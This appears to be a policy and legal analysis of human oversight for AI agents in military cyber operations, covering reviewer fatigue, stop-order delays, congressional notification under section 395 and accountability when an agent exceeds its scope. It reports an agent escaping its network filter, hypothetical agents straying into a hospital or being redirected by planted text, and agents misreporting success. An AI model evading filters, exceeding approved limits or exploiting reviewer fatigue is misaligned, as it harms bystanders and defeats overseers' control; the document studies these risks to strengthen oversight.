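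An adversary can deliberately make human approval less reliable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without reading. Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause that fatigue or to show reviewers reassuring summaries. A foreign unit that knew an officer had to approve every step could set up hundreds of decoy servers to tire the officer with approval requests.

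One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see what the AI recommends. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that this reduces overreliance, but that people like such systems less. In a cyber operation, an officer would look at the evidence about a server and decide whether to disable it before seeing what the agent proposed. This would take longer than two minutes, so it suits only a few important decisions.

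A command can also test its reviewers by planting requests they should refuse. If an officer approves four of ten planted requests, the command shouldn't count that officer's approval as a safeguard.

### Approve what nobody can undo

Reviewers have more time for each decision if fewer actions reach them. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft says that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. In The Cipher Brief and Oktenli's Modern War Institute commentary, the need for human review depends mainly on whether someone can reverse the action. Oktenli would let a system act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, such as collecting more sensor data, but would require a person to authorize anything that risks irreversible harm. The system would also refer a decision to a person when there was less reason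 to trust its inputs, or when a proposed action didn't match its own assessment.

One reviewer is enough as long as no more than 30 of the agent's 360 actions an hour need approval. If 5 percent need approval, the reviewer gets 18 an hour and can spend more than three minutes on each. If 20 percent do, the command needs three reviewers to handle 72 an hour.

Sorting the actions is harder than it sounds:

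| Action | Whether anyone can undo it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Take a website offline for an hour | Mostly, though its users don't get the hour back | Allow within the approved scope |
| Change a server's settings | Only if someone saved the old ones | Allow if the tool saves and can restore them; otherwise require approval |
| Delete files | Only if there is a backup that works | Require approval |
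| Enter a new machine | No, because the owner may notice and learn how the agent got in | Require approval, unless the scope already names the machine |

The last row causes the most trouble. An agent that searches a network for its target may enter dozens of machines, and it will spend most of its time waiting if an officer must approve each entry. Leaving a machine doesn't restore the operation's secrecy or undo the offense to the country where the machine is, but a commander will be tempted to call entry reversible because the agent can leave again. Sorting by reversibility therefore works much better for an agent with named targets than for one that finds its own.

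The tool or the gate, rather than the agent, should classify each action as reversible or irreversible. If the agent classifies its own actions and wrongly treats files as backed up, it will delete them without requesting approval. Reversible actions still need an encoded limit on their number, because a thousand one-hour outages could do more damage than one deleted file.

### What finishes before a stop order works

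A supervisor can't stop an action that finishes before they intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the best published figure for how quickly a stop order works. The system it describes, which tracks and stops the company's research jobs, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a delay in stopping jobs with OpenAI's Control Room. Once someone marks a job for stopping, the system refuses the job's next request for model output, but stored permissions can let requests through for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests by default.

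An agent that acts every ten seconds finishes three or four more actions in the 35 seconds after somebody decides to stop it, and one that acts every two seconds finishes 17 or 18. If the officer first spends two minutes working out whether an action was wrong, the total delay is 155 seconds, and the slower agent finishes 15 or 16 more actions.

Noticing the problem can take much longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on September 20, before OpenAI announced Control Room. An agent in training found a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the training run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff eventually stopped it by hand. The last column shows how many actions an agent acting every ten seconds would have taken by each point.

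| Event | Time since the agent's first successful query | Actions finished |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert | About 12 minutes | 72 |
| A staff member acknowledges it | About 15 minutes | 90 |
| Staff end the run | About 2 hours 42 minutes | About 970 |

If the staff member had ordered a stop at 15 minutes and it had taken 35 seconds, the agent would have finished about 94 actions instead of 970. The first 72 would still have happened before anyone had a reason to look. A commander who hears that an agent can be stopped within 35 seconds should ask how long it takes to notice that it needs stopping, and when someone last tested the stop control, since OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work.

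Control Room stops a model from producing more output, but it can't recall a command that has already reached a foreign server. A stop order for an offensive operation therefore has to halt the agent and also end the effects already in progress, for example by restarting the websites it took down. Such a system also wouldn't help with an agent running inside an isolated network.

Americans for Responsible Innovation instead wants Congress to slow lethal autonomous weapons down by requiring that a person have at least five seconds to intervene before an attack, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defenses. The group argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven. One of the studies it relies on tested drivers in simulated automated cars.

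An officer can't find out who rents a server in five seconds, though that may be enough time to see that a supposed truck is a school bus. The volunteers in the approval experiment spent 16 seconds on the shortest prompt and still got most of the unsafe requests wrong. The agent would have to pause for 155 seconds to give a watching officer two minutes to judge an action and still stop it, while waiting for approval would take only 120 seconds. For irreversible actions, a delay is therefore slower than approval and also less safe, because the action goes ahead if the officer is looking elsewhere.

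### Whether an unreviewed action has authority

If most actions finish before anyone can intervene, it is debatable whether the commander authorized them. Oktenli argues in the Modern War Institute commentary that when a system acts by default while a person watches, any action it completes before that person can intervene was in practice "taken without authority". The commander bears the consequences of a decision that somebody else, or nobody, made. By this standard, a supervisor who needs 155 seconds to stop an agent that acts every ten seconds has authorized almost none of its actions.

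*Machines Under Command*, published in the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine *The American Mind*, compares commanding an AI agent to commanding an air defense unit. Air defense units already work under one of three settings. "Weapons hold" allows them to fire only in self-defense or on a specific order, "weapons tight" only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything they haven't identified as friendly. A commander uses judgment in choosing the setting, and soldiers don't ask permission for each shot. The commander of an AI agent would likewise exercise authority by approving its limits.

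Others defend this view on practical grounds. The columnist Joey Gagnard writes in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that a commander can "delegate control to a machine while maintaining command." Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that final approval comes too late, because the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave a person few options. Approving every earlier step would be too slow, so they propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand.

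The reply is convincing when the limits settle what the agent may do. If the Secretary of Defense allows four outages of one website, the Secretary has decided on all four, whether or not an officer watches them. The reply is less convincing when the agent has to decide whether a target fits the limits. A "weapons tight" order forbids firing at anything that isn't positively identified, but the identification can still be wrong.

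The American Mind also supports the looser settings in a declared conflict in the Taiwan Strait, where there would be few civilians and warships are easy to recognize. In downtown Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, it calls for a person to authorize each attack. Few cyber operations would meet the conditions it describes in the Strait. A rented server that holds both a foreign unit's software and a clinic's records is much more like Tehran, so by the reply's reasoning, an officer should approve each action against a shared server.

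The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the model to enforce the commander's limits, which is one way of exercising authority in advance. He doesn't want to slow agents to human speed, because he thinks that would give adversaries the advantage. The remaining dispute is about actions that fall outside the limits, or that fall inside them only because the agent misread the facts. Nobody decided on those actions, either beforehand or at the time. But under the US position, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes it, people are still responsible for them, including those who design or approve the system.

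### Review the record afterward

Later review can't prevent a mistake, but it may be the only check on most of what a fast agent does. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, points out that an audit trail supplies the evidence for holding a commander to account and doesn't absolve them.

Reading the whole record is rarely practical. In a 72-hour operation at full speed, the agent takes 25,920 actions. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each action would need 864 hours, or 108 eight-hour days.

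Reviewing a random sample takes much less time. Reading 300 actions would take ten hours and, as with test runs, would reveal a 1 percent failure rate about 95 percent of the time. But if only one action is disastrous, the sample has only about a 1 percent chance of including it. It makes more sense to read every irreversible action and sample the rest, and to do both during the operation, so that the agent doesn't repeat an error for three days.

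The record should come from software that logs what the agent did, since an agent may mistakenly report success. Hossain and colleagues built their monitor this way, so it never relies on the agent's own account.

### How Army Cyber Command supervises its agents

As of October 2026, Lieutenant General Eubank still had a human in the loop for all of Army Cyber Command's work with agents. According to Ceder, each agent has the same work role as a human, and every team of agents checks in with the human team daily. DefenseScoop reports that operators check an agent's work before the two move on to their next task.

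Checking by the task seems looser than approving every action. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take 8,640 actions between daily check-ins. That may be adequate for routine work on the Army's own network, where the command can usually repair a mistake, but it would be a poor model for an agent on someone else's servers.

People first watch an agent do a routine task, and a governance board within the command then decides whether it may do that task unsupervised. Deciding task by task is sensible, because an agent that sorts logs reliably may still be bad at choosing targets. But the command hasn't said publicly who sits on the board, how much evidence it requires or whether a permission lapses when the agent gets a new model. It is also unclear whether the board could approve an agent for offensive work or whether someone more senior would have to.

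Eubank said that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point." He credited a tight framework that treats each agent like a beginner. The record is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents have performed.

The board's decisions may also become harder to reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated work wears down the skills that oversight requires, and that people are least prepared for the rare events in which those skills matter most. If an agent does a task alone for two years, the officers who could have spotted its mistakes may have forgotten how, or left. The command could have officers regularly do some of the released tasks themselves, which would help maintain their skills and let the command measure how often people get those tasks wrong.

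## Notify Congress within 48 hours

Four congressional committees also review offensive cyber operations afterward, but they rely on the Pentagon to tell them what happened. Under section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must send them written notice of any "sensitive military cyber operation" no later than 48 hours "following such operation." That deadline is clear when operators disable one server on one night, but it is much harder to apply to an AI agent that works for three weeks and picks new targets along the way.

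### What section 395 requires

The notice goes to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and the Senate, but not to the intelligence committees. The Secretary is responsible for the notice even if a subordinate approved the operation, so a delegation should require subordinates to report quickly enough for the Secretary to meet the deadline.

Congress replaced the whole definition of a sensitive operation in the 2021 defense authorization act, so older commentary may describe a different test. An operation now has to meet three conditions:

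- The US armed forces carry it out. It can be offensive or defensive.
- They intend a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organization or on a country, including the country's armed forces and its proxy forces elsewhere. The United States must not be fighting the target, or must not have publicly acknowledged that it is.
- Someone determines that the operation has at least one medium or high risk, or the Secretary decides that reporting it is appropriate.

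The listed risks are the estimated collateral effects, the intelligence gain or loss, the probability of political retaliation, the probability of unwanted detection, and the actual collateral effects. The section doesn't define "medium" or specify who makes the determination, so both are presumably left to the department's own planning rules.

Calling an operation defensive doesn't avoid the duty. A pre-authorized response that disables a foreign army's server counts if it meets the other conditions.

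The second condition leaves out groups like Grey Heron, the fictional ransomware group, which is neither a country nor a terrorist organization. If an agent took the group's website offline along with 40 small businesses and a clinic, section 395 wouldn't require a notice. It might if the group worked as a country's proxy, or if the State Department had listed it as a terrorist organization, as it did with several Latin American cartels in 2025. The section also excludes operations against a country that the United States is openly fighting, however risky they are.

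The 48-hour notice requirement also excludes pure preparation, because it covers only operations that the armed forces intend to have an effect. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argued that section 395 wouldn't change the oversight of certain operations, particularly those that prepare for a conventional attack. It addressed an earlier definition, but the current one still appears to exclude operations in which an agent only gains access for later use. Human operators may gain access weeks before they cause an effect, and someone usually has to approve the second step. An agent with permission for both steps could take them seconds apart, so the committees would have no separate stage to ask about.

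Section 395 exempts covert action, which has its own reporting rules, and training exercises if every nation where the exercise's "intended effects" will occur has consented. If an agent escaped from a practice range in Georgia and disabled a company's server in Germany, the training exception might still apply because the exercise's intended effects were all on the range. Even without the exception, the accident would probably not meet the definition of a reportable operation, because nobody intended an effect on Germany.

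The Secretary must also give the committees the department's procedures for complying and notify them of any change at least 14 days before adopting it. The committees can object during that time but cannot veto the change. Because this notice requirement covers only changes to the procedures, the department would not have to notify the committees if it applied its existing procedures, unchanged, to AI agents.

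If someone leaks a sensitive operation, the Secretary must ensure that the committees hear about it immediately, as far as practicable. The Secretary can do this orally and follow up with a signed written notice within 48 hours. This rule probably doesn't apply when a foreign security company finds an agent on a customer's machine and publishes its analysis, since that isn't a leak in the ordinary sense. The committees might then learn of the operation from the news.

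The official copy of section 395, dated August 2025, is probably still current, although it predates the 2026 defense authorization act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes no amendment to the section, but it covers only selected provisions of the act.

### Other reports to Congress

Several other duties overlap with section 395, and each has a gap where AI agents are concerned.

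| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Gap for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapons (section 396) | Using a cyber capability as a weapon after a military department has approved it for that use under international law | 48 hours after the use | Lawyers may decide that the agent isn't a weapon |
| Quarterly briefing (section 484) | Any offensive military cyber operation, or a significant defensive one | The briefing after the quarter ends | The briefing may come months later |
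| Autonomous weapons (section 130g) | A waiver under Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the waiver | The directive's cyber exclusion means no waiver is needed |
| War Powers Resolution | Sending armed forces into hostilities, among other cases | 48 hours | Running software remotely may not count |

Section 396 of the U.S. Code could cover some operations that section 395 misses, because it has no risk threshold and no list of targets. It would require notice of a low-risk attack on Grey Heron if the military had approved the agent as a weapon. But it covers only weapons that have passed a legal review, so it wouldn't require notice if a commander used a cyber weapon that no lawyer had approved. Congress would presumably most want to know about that case. An agent could cause it by itself if it wrote a new tool during an operation.

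The committees also receive the combined results of the legal reviews every quarter. These could show that lawyers approved nine of ten capabilities without revealing which one they rejected or whether any of the ten was an AI agent.

The quarterly briefing has the broadest scope. Under section 484 of the U.S. Code, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the commander of Cyber Command and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, or people from their offices, must brief the same four committees on all offensive operations, including clandestine ones. They must also cover any presidential directives and delegations of authority received since the last briefing. The committees should therefore learn of a new delegation for AI-run operations within a few months, even if the White House never publishes it. The briefers leave behind a classified summary sheet, known as a placemat, and an unclassified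 memorandum.

Section 130g is new. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, lists the waiver policy among the notable provisions of the 2026 defense act. As PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* sets out, the Secretary must explain why the department granted the waiver, which system it covers and how long it should last. The section also applies to any successor to the directive. If the Secretary's overdue update dropped the cyber exclusion, waivers for cyber agents would become reportable without further action by Congress. (Section 394, on military cyber operations, used to carry the number 130g, so an old citation to that number may refer to something else.)

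The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities or, in some cases, into foreign territory. A report of hostilities also starts a 60-day limit on using those forces without Congress's approval. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that its operations weren't "hostilities," partly because American forces faced little risk. Government lawyers could make that argument even more easily about cyberattacks by software that officers run from Maryland.

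### Risk estimates written before launch

Planners estimate most of the risks in section 395 before an operation. If an agent finds its own targets, those estimates can become obsolete without anybody revising them.

Suppose the Secretary approves the use of an agent to disable any foreign server that sends commands to the malicious software in the water utilities. The unit's known servers are all in one country and have no other customers, so planners rate every risk low. On the second day, the agent finds the backup server, which is in a second country and also holds a clinic's records, and disables it.

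The risk of retaliation is the hardest to update under the text of Section 395, which ties it to the political-military assessment "contained within the associated concept of operations." If the planners never considered the second country, the document contains no estimate of how that country's government would react. A lawyer could argue that the operation still counts as low-risk because no estimate rates the risk as medium or high.

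The risk of detection grows as the agent spreads. If each machine it enters carries an independent 2 percent chance of detection, the overall risk passes 50 percent at the 35th machine. A low estimate could therefore be reasonable for one machine even when the estimate for the whole operation should be high.

The risk to intelligence can change just as quickly. The NSA might have been reading the backup server for years, and the agent would have had no reason to ask.

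The better reading is that officials must reassess an operation as the facts change. Someone who wanted to avoid a notice could claim that only the estimates made before launch matter, but the list includes both a medium or high "collateral effects estimate" and an operation that will "result in" medium or high collateral effects. The second would add almost nothing to the first if both referred to the same forecast.

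A drafter can avoid the dispute by requiring a new estimate whenever the agent reaches a country the plan didn't assess, reaches a machine with other users, or enters more machines than the planners assumed. The agent should pause until an officer has made the estimate. If it can't pause, the officer should treat the risk as medium in the meantime.

### When the 48 hours start

Suppose the agent starts work at 09:00 on Monday, February 1, 2027. At 14:00 on Tuesday, February 2, it disables the backup server, and the clinic loses access to its records. Officers would rate this loss as a medium collateral effect. The agent moves on to other servers and stops at 14:00 on Tuesday, February 23.

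| Event that starts the clock | Notice due | Time since the clinic lost its records |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the agent | Wednesday, February 3, 09:00 | 19 hours |
| The act that made the operation sensitive | Thursday, February 4, 14:00 | 2 days |
| An officer's discovery of that act, on Friday at 09:00 | Sunday, February 7, 09:00 | Almost 5 days |
| End of the operation | Thursday, February 25, 14:00 | 23 days |

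If only the estimates made before launch count, the Secretary never has to send a notice. The committees would first hear about the clinic at the quarterly briefing, which couldn't cover the full first quarter until April 1, 58 days after the act.

Counting the 48 hours from launch doesn't work because the deadline can pass before there is anything to report. That would have happened if the agent had reached the clinic's server on Thursday instead of Tuesday.

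Starting the 48-hour clock at the end of the operation is closest to the ordinary meaning of "following such operation." But Congress seems to have taken the phrase from a law about very different operations. Section 130f of the U.S. Code covers lethal strikes, captures, hostage rescues and self-defense. Congress passed that law in 2013, added the 48-hour limit in 2016 and used nearly the same main sentence for cyber operations in 2017. A raid on a compound is usually over by morning, so it rarely matters whether the clock starts when the raid begins or when it ends.

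If the 48 hours run from the end of an operation rather than its start, Congress could learn of an agent's operation three weeks later, or more. An agent told to cut off a unit that keeps renting new servers might never finish, so the notice would never come due. The department could also postpone notice by extending the operation.

The text does not support starting the 48-hour clock on discovery, which would also give a command an incentive to read its logs late. The cybercrime memorandum has the same flaw. Still, the Secretary can't report something that nobody in the department knows, so in practice meeting the deadline depends on good monitoring.

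The 48 hours are best counted from the act that made the operation sensitive. Section 395 requires the Secretary to report "promptly," and a 23-day wait is hard to call prompt if officers learned about the clinic in the first week. The section also defines a sensitive operation as "an action," but this is limited support for counting from a single act, because the section goes on to describe the action as an offensive or defensive "cyber operation," which may involve many acts.

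This reading is also safer for the department, because a notice sent by February 4 would still be on time if the clock instead started on discovery or at the end of the operation. However, the first notice would be incomplete, and the Secretary would have to send another when the operation ended.

### Whether thousands of actions make one operation

An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 191,880 actions between 09:00 on February 1 and 14:00 on February 23 (533 hours at 360 an hour). Section 395 doesn't specify whether these actions count as one operation or many.

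If each action were a separate operation, someone would have to assess the risk of every one. Even if only one in a thousand were sensitive, the Secretary would have to send Congress about 192 notices, or more than eight a day. Committee staff would soon stop reading them carefully, as reviewers do when an agent asks for approval too often.

Splitting a campaign into separate operations could also avoid the notice requirement. Disabling one small company's server for an hour might be low risk. Doing the same to 500 companies could affect a whole country's economy, but if each outage were its own operation, none would reach "medium" risk.

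Treating everything as one operation solves that problem but lets the department delay its notice until the end. A department that wanted to tell Congress as little as possible could treat the actions as separate when it assessed their risk and as a single operation when it counted the 48 hours. The section's text doesn't forbid this. The procedures that the Secretary gives the committees might, but they don't appear to be public.

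It makes more sense to count one approved concept of operations as one operation and to assess the total risk of everything the agent does under it. The first act that raises that risk to medium would start the 48 hours. The Secretary would send another notice if the agent caused effects in a new country or if any risk later rose to medium or high. In the February example, that would probably mean two or three notices and a closing report.

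Officials could still get around this rule by dividing one campaign into 20 concepts of operations, each with low risks. The committees could catch this in the quarterly briefings if the briefers grouped operations by adversary as well as by command.

### Logs and alerts that make the deadline possible

If the 48 hours start when an act occurs, the command can't meet the deadline unless it notices the act in time. With daily log checks, half of that time could pass before anyone knew there was something to report. A drafter should therefore require an automatic alert for events that might change the risk.

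| Risk in section 395 | Event that should alert an officer |
|---|---|
| Collateral effects | Another customer's service at the same address goes offline, or the agent finds medical or industrial equipment |
| Intelligence gain or loss | The target matches a system that another agency has asked the command to leave alone |
| Political retaliation | The agent reaches a country that the concept of operations didn't assess |
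| Detection | Someone changes passwords, cuts off the agent's access or publishes a description of its software |

The check on intelligence losses is awkward to automate. A list of the systems the NSA is reading would be among its most closely guarded secrets, so storing it on the agent's own computer would be reckless. The NSA could run the check itself and return only a yes or no. But if the agent's operators could ask about any machine, those answers could still reveal which systems the NSA is reading, so the NSA would have to limit who could ask.

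Software outside the AI model should log each act that causes an effect, including the time, the machine, its country, the effect and when it ended. It should also record the model's version and the risk estimate at the time of the act. Without the estimate, nobody could show later when the operation became sensitive. Every entry should use the same time zone to prevent disputes over whether a notice was late.

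The alert then has to reach someone who can decide whether the operation has become sensitive. Section 395 has no exception for weekends, so that person needs a deputy on call. The command could also prepare most of the notice before launch, leaving blank only the affected machine, the harm and the time.

None of this would work for an agent like the one the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE. That agent would send little back from inside an isolated network and then delete itself, so the command might never learn that it had damaged a hospital's system. The honest approach would be to assume from the start that such an operation carries a medium risk and to notify the committees within 48 hours of launch.

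### Whether notice afterward is enough

Supporters of the present rule can point out that the committees have no power to approve or reject an operation. Their main tools are hearings, budgets and new laws, which take months. Getting notice a few weeks earlier would rarely change how the committees use these tools.

Notifying Congress during an operation would also mean more people knew about the agent while it was still on the unit's machines, and a leak could allow the unit to remove it. Congress accepted notice after the fact for raids and strikes, in which people die, so it might seem strange to demand notice before a server goes offline.

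A raid is over by the time the committees hear about it, but an AI agent that made a mistake at a clinic might still be running and making the same mistake elsewhere. A committee chair can't order the Secretary to stop the agent but can call and ask why it's still running, and a Secretary who needs the committee's support for the next budget has reason to listen.

The second country could protest publicly two days after the clinic lost its records. If the department waited until the operation ended to notify the committees, members of Congress might first hear about it from a foreign government.

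Congress has not always accepted secrecy as a reason to delay notice. The President must generally report a covert action finding to the intelligence committees before the action begins.

Notice after the fact is reasonable when people have chosen the targets and the operation is short, since the committees then learn about the decision and its result at about the same time. But if an agent chooses targets for weeks and the 48 hours start only when it stops, the notice comes too late. Notice before each act would be impossible at 360 acts an hour, and the committees wouldn't want it.

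The committees could instead receive notice of the approval, since that is when the Secretary decides how much discretion to give the agent. Section 130f already requires the Secretary to notify the committees within 48 hours after the department designates a foreign partner force as eligible for American protection under collective self-defense, whether or not any fighting has happened.

Cyber operations also have part of such a rule. Under the 2019 law on delegated authority, the Armed Services committees must receive the list of countries within 15 days after the Secretary approves a concept of operations. If the Secretary approved the February operation on the day it began, that notice could arrive as late as February 16, two weeks after the clinic lost its records. A 48-hour deadline would require it by February 3. The notice should also describe the targets an agent may select, the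 maximum number of machines it may affect and the event that ends the operation, because a list of countries includes none of this information.

### The 2026 and 2027 defense bills

Congress has shown more interest in AI incidents than in changing the 48-hour rule. The 2026 defense act added the waiver notices in section 130g and created a team to set standards for assessing the department's AI models. However, the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no new duty to notify Congress when an AI system exceeds its limits during an operation.

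The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would go further by requiring the department to collect reports of AI incidents in one place. Incidents would include unintended harm, operation outside approved "safety, legal, or mission guardrails," and near misses that could have caused significant harm.

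This definition would cover much that section 395 leaves out. It has no list of adversaries, so it would apply to Grey Heron. It also covers development and testing, so it would apply to an agent that escaped from a practice range. But Congress would receive only an annual report, from 2027 through 2031. The report would give the number of incidents, the main trends and any recommendations, so it might include the clinic only in the count of incidents.

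The same draft would require the department to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies again within a year. Twice a year through 2032, the Secretary would report which systems and uses the department had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. The new policies would also cover AI that influences decisions "associated with the employment of force." As with the Senate's proposal on human judgment, the department could argue that most cyber operations fall short of force and exclude them.

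The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill describes a similar incident repository, along with a legal requirement to review autonomous weapons and AI capabilities. Its list of cyber provisions doesn't mention section 395. One provision could even widen the gap by letting Cyber Command hire companies to gain and maintain access to foreign systems, using equipment the companies own and operate. Military personnel or cleared civilian employees of the department would supervise. Gaining access isn't normally meant to cause an effect, and lawyers could dispute whether the armed forces "carried out" work done by a contractor's agent. If that agent accidentally crashed a foreign router, the department could use either argument to justify not sending a notice.

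It's uncertain whether any of this will become law. The House passed its bill in July, as Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced, but the passed version may differ from the May draft. In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's bill was withdrawn on July 23 (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, and no final act appears to have followed by early December. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't finish one before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

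A short amendment to section 395 would strengthen the 48-hour rule more than either incident program would. It could start the 48 hours at the first act that makes an operation sensitive, count everything under one approval as one operation, and require notice when the Secretary lets software select targets. Section 395 contains no penalty for late notice, so Congress would also have to consider how to enforce the deadline. The usual method is to withhold money. For example, another part of the House Armed Services Committee's draft would withhold a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary's office until the Secretary certifies that the department is complying with a specified law.

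The Secretary could make most of these changes without waiting for Congress. Section 395 already covers an operation against a country or terrorist organization that the Secretary considers appropriate to report, whatever its estimated risk. The Secretary could decide to report every such operation in which an agent chooses its own targets, and could define when the 48 hours start in the department's procedures. For a delegation that takes effect on March 1, 2027, the committees would need to receive the changed procedures by February 15.

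## Answer for an operation that exceeds its approved scope

Suppose Grey Heron, the fictional ransomware group, moves its website to a rented server in a NATO country. That country's government agrees to a 12-hour outage of the server, and the Secretary of Defense authorizes an agent to cause it. Grey Heron has also stolen files from a hospital in the same country, and the rented server still has an open connection to the hospital's network. At 03:00 the agent follows that connection and shuts down the hospital's records system. Staff switch to paper and postpone 30 surgeries.

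Three different failures could have produced this outage, and different people would be answerable for each.

### Three failures behind one outage

The officer running the agent might have given it an unapproved task, such as finding and taking down the group's other copies of the files. The agent would then have followed an instruction that the officer had no authority to give.

Alternatively, the limit might have been sound, but the agent broke it. The scope named one server, and nobody told the agent to go further. But it lost access to the website, found the connection and used it, much as models in the 2026 tests strayed after losing their targets. The gate allowed the traffic because it all passed through the approved address.

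The agent might also have obeyed a badly written limit. For example, the scope might have covered "any machine connected to the server that holds the stolen files." The drafter meant Grey Heron's backups, but the hospital holds the same files because they are its own records.

| | Unapproved task | Broken limit | Badly written limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | If the approval didn't make clear who could assign tasks | If the limit was only an instruction when a gate could have enforced it | Usually the most answerable |
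| Approver | If the approver had tolerated earlier unapproved tasks | If the test results were poor or missing | If a careful reader would have noticed the problem |
| Operator | Usually the most answerable | If the operator ignored an alert or turned off the gate | If the operator saw the problem and kept quiet |
| Tester | Rarely | If the tests left out lost targets and connected networks | If nobody tried the wording on a bystander's system |
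| Supplier | Rarely | If it hid a known fault or changed the model | Rarely |

Failures can also combine, as when an officer assigns an unapproved task and a faulty gate lets it reach the hospital. An adversary may also be involved, so Baldoni, writing for CEPA, wants investigators to determine whether someone ordered the harmful behavior, the agent acted unexpectedly, or it malfunctioned or was hijacked. If Grey Heron had planted text on its server to lure the agent into the hospital, the group would share the blame, but the command would still have to explain why planted text was enough to redirect the agent.

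### From the alert to the suspension

At 03:06, monitoring software finds a mention of medical records in the agent's log and alerts an officer. The officer should stop the agent immediately, before working out whether it has left its scope. The officer should also stop every other copy of the agent and any other operation that uses the same model or wording, since those could be making the same mistake.

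The supplier may be able to help, because a company that hosts an agent may have direct technical control over it that the government lacks, as CEPA's article points out. But NSPM-11 restricts companies from disabling systems without the government's knowledge and approval, so the command should agree on an emergency procedure with the supplier before launch.

Next, officers should preserve the tasks people typed, the approved scope, the gate's log, the model version and whatever the agent had stored about its progress. Without the typed tasks, nobody could tell an unapproved task from a broken limit. An agent that deletes itself when it stops, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's to do, would destroy much of this evidence. Someone outside the operating team should hold a copy, because the operator may be at fault.

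Containing the effects is hard because an officer would have to enter the hospital's network again to restart the records system, and nobody approved the first entry. An officer who doesn't know the system could also make the outage worse. It is usually better to give the hospital's technicians an exact list of what the agent changed. The scope could allow one exception, letting a tool reverse the agent's last change if it had saved the earlier settings.

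The report up the chain of command shouldn't wait for an explanation of what went wrong. By 03:30 the commander should know which system is down, in which country, and whether the agent has stopped. The Secretary should know before the ally's defense minister calls. Section 395 might not require a notice to Congress about an operation against a criminal group, but the committees will probably learn about an affected hospital even without one. For the cybercrime program, Just Security proposed that the coordination center disclose any operation that exceeds its approved scope to the committees on defense, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs.

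Commanders have a separate duty to report alleged or suspected violations of the law of war, according to Ney (2020) in *Brief Overview of the Law of War*. Under the department's directive, credible information is enough to trigger a report, and the duty also covers conduct outside armed conflict that would be a war crime within one. An accidental outage probably isn't a war crime, but the unit that caused it shouldn't decide that.

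GAO, Congress's auditor, found that Africa Command's reporting policy used an outdated definition of a reportable incident, so the command might not learn of every allegation. A drafter should check that the command running the agent uses the current definition.

Officials should tell the ally and the hospital within the first hour. No published US rule appears to require this, and a warning can expose an operation that is still under way elsewhere. But here the ally already knows about the operation, so silence would protect little, and each hour of delay could postpone more surgeries. If the ally didn't know, its national cybersecurity agency could pass the list of changes to the hospital without naming the source.

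The investigators should come from outside the chain that approved the operation. In an isolated copy of the network, they can restore the agent to its state just before it entered the hospital and rerun the episode many times. If the agent enters the hospital in 12 of 100 reruns, 50 tests of similar cases beforehand would have had only about a 0.2 percent chance of missing the problem (0.88^50), so skipping them would look careless. If the agent does it once in 10,000 reruns, even 300 tests would have had about a 97 percent chance of missing it.

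Investigators should also question the reviewers in person. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that a written assurance is easy to fabricate, but a false account is much harder to sustain through follow-up questions about who read the record and what they weighed. They propose this for legislative oversight and say they know of no direct test of it in classified settings.

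Last, the Secretary should suspend or narrow the delegation to match the failure. If someone gave the agent an unapproved task, the Secretary might restrict who can instruct it. If the agent broke a limit, the Secretary should suspend every approval that relies on the same model and gate. If the limit was badly written, other approvals should be searched for the same phrase. The suspension should take effect automatically, and a named official should decide when to lift it, because the commander who wants the operation finished will always have a reason to resume.

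### What military law can punish

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for the armed forces, covers most cases in which an operation exceeds its approved scope. The offense of failing to obey a lawful order requires that the accused knew of the order, had a duty to obey it and did not (Department of Defense, 2015). If the execute order includes the approved scope, an officer who knowingly gives the agent a task outside that scope has violated the order.

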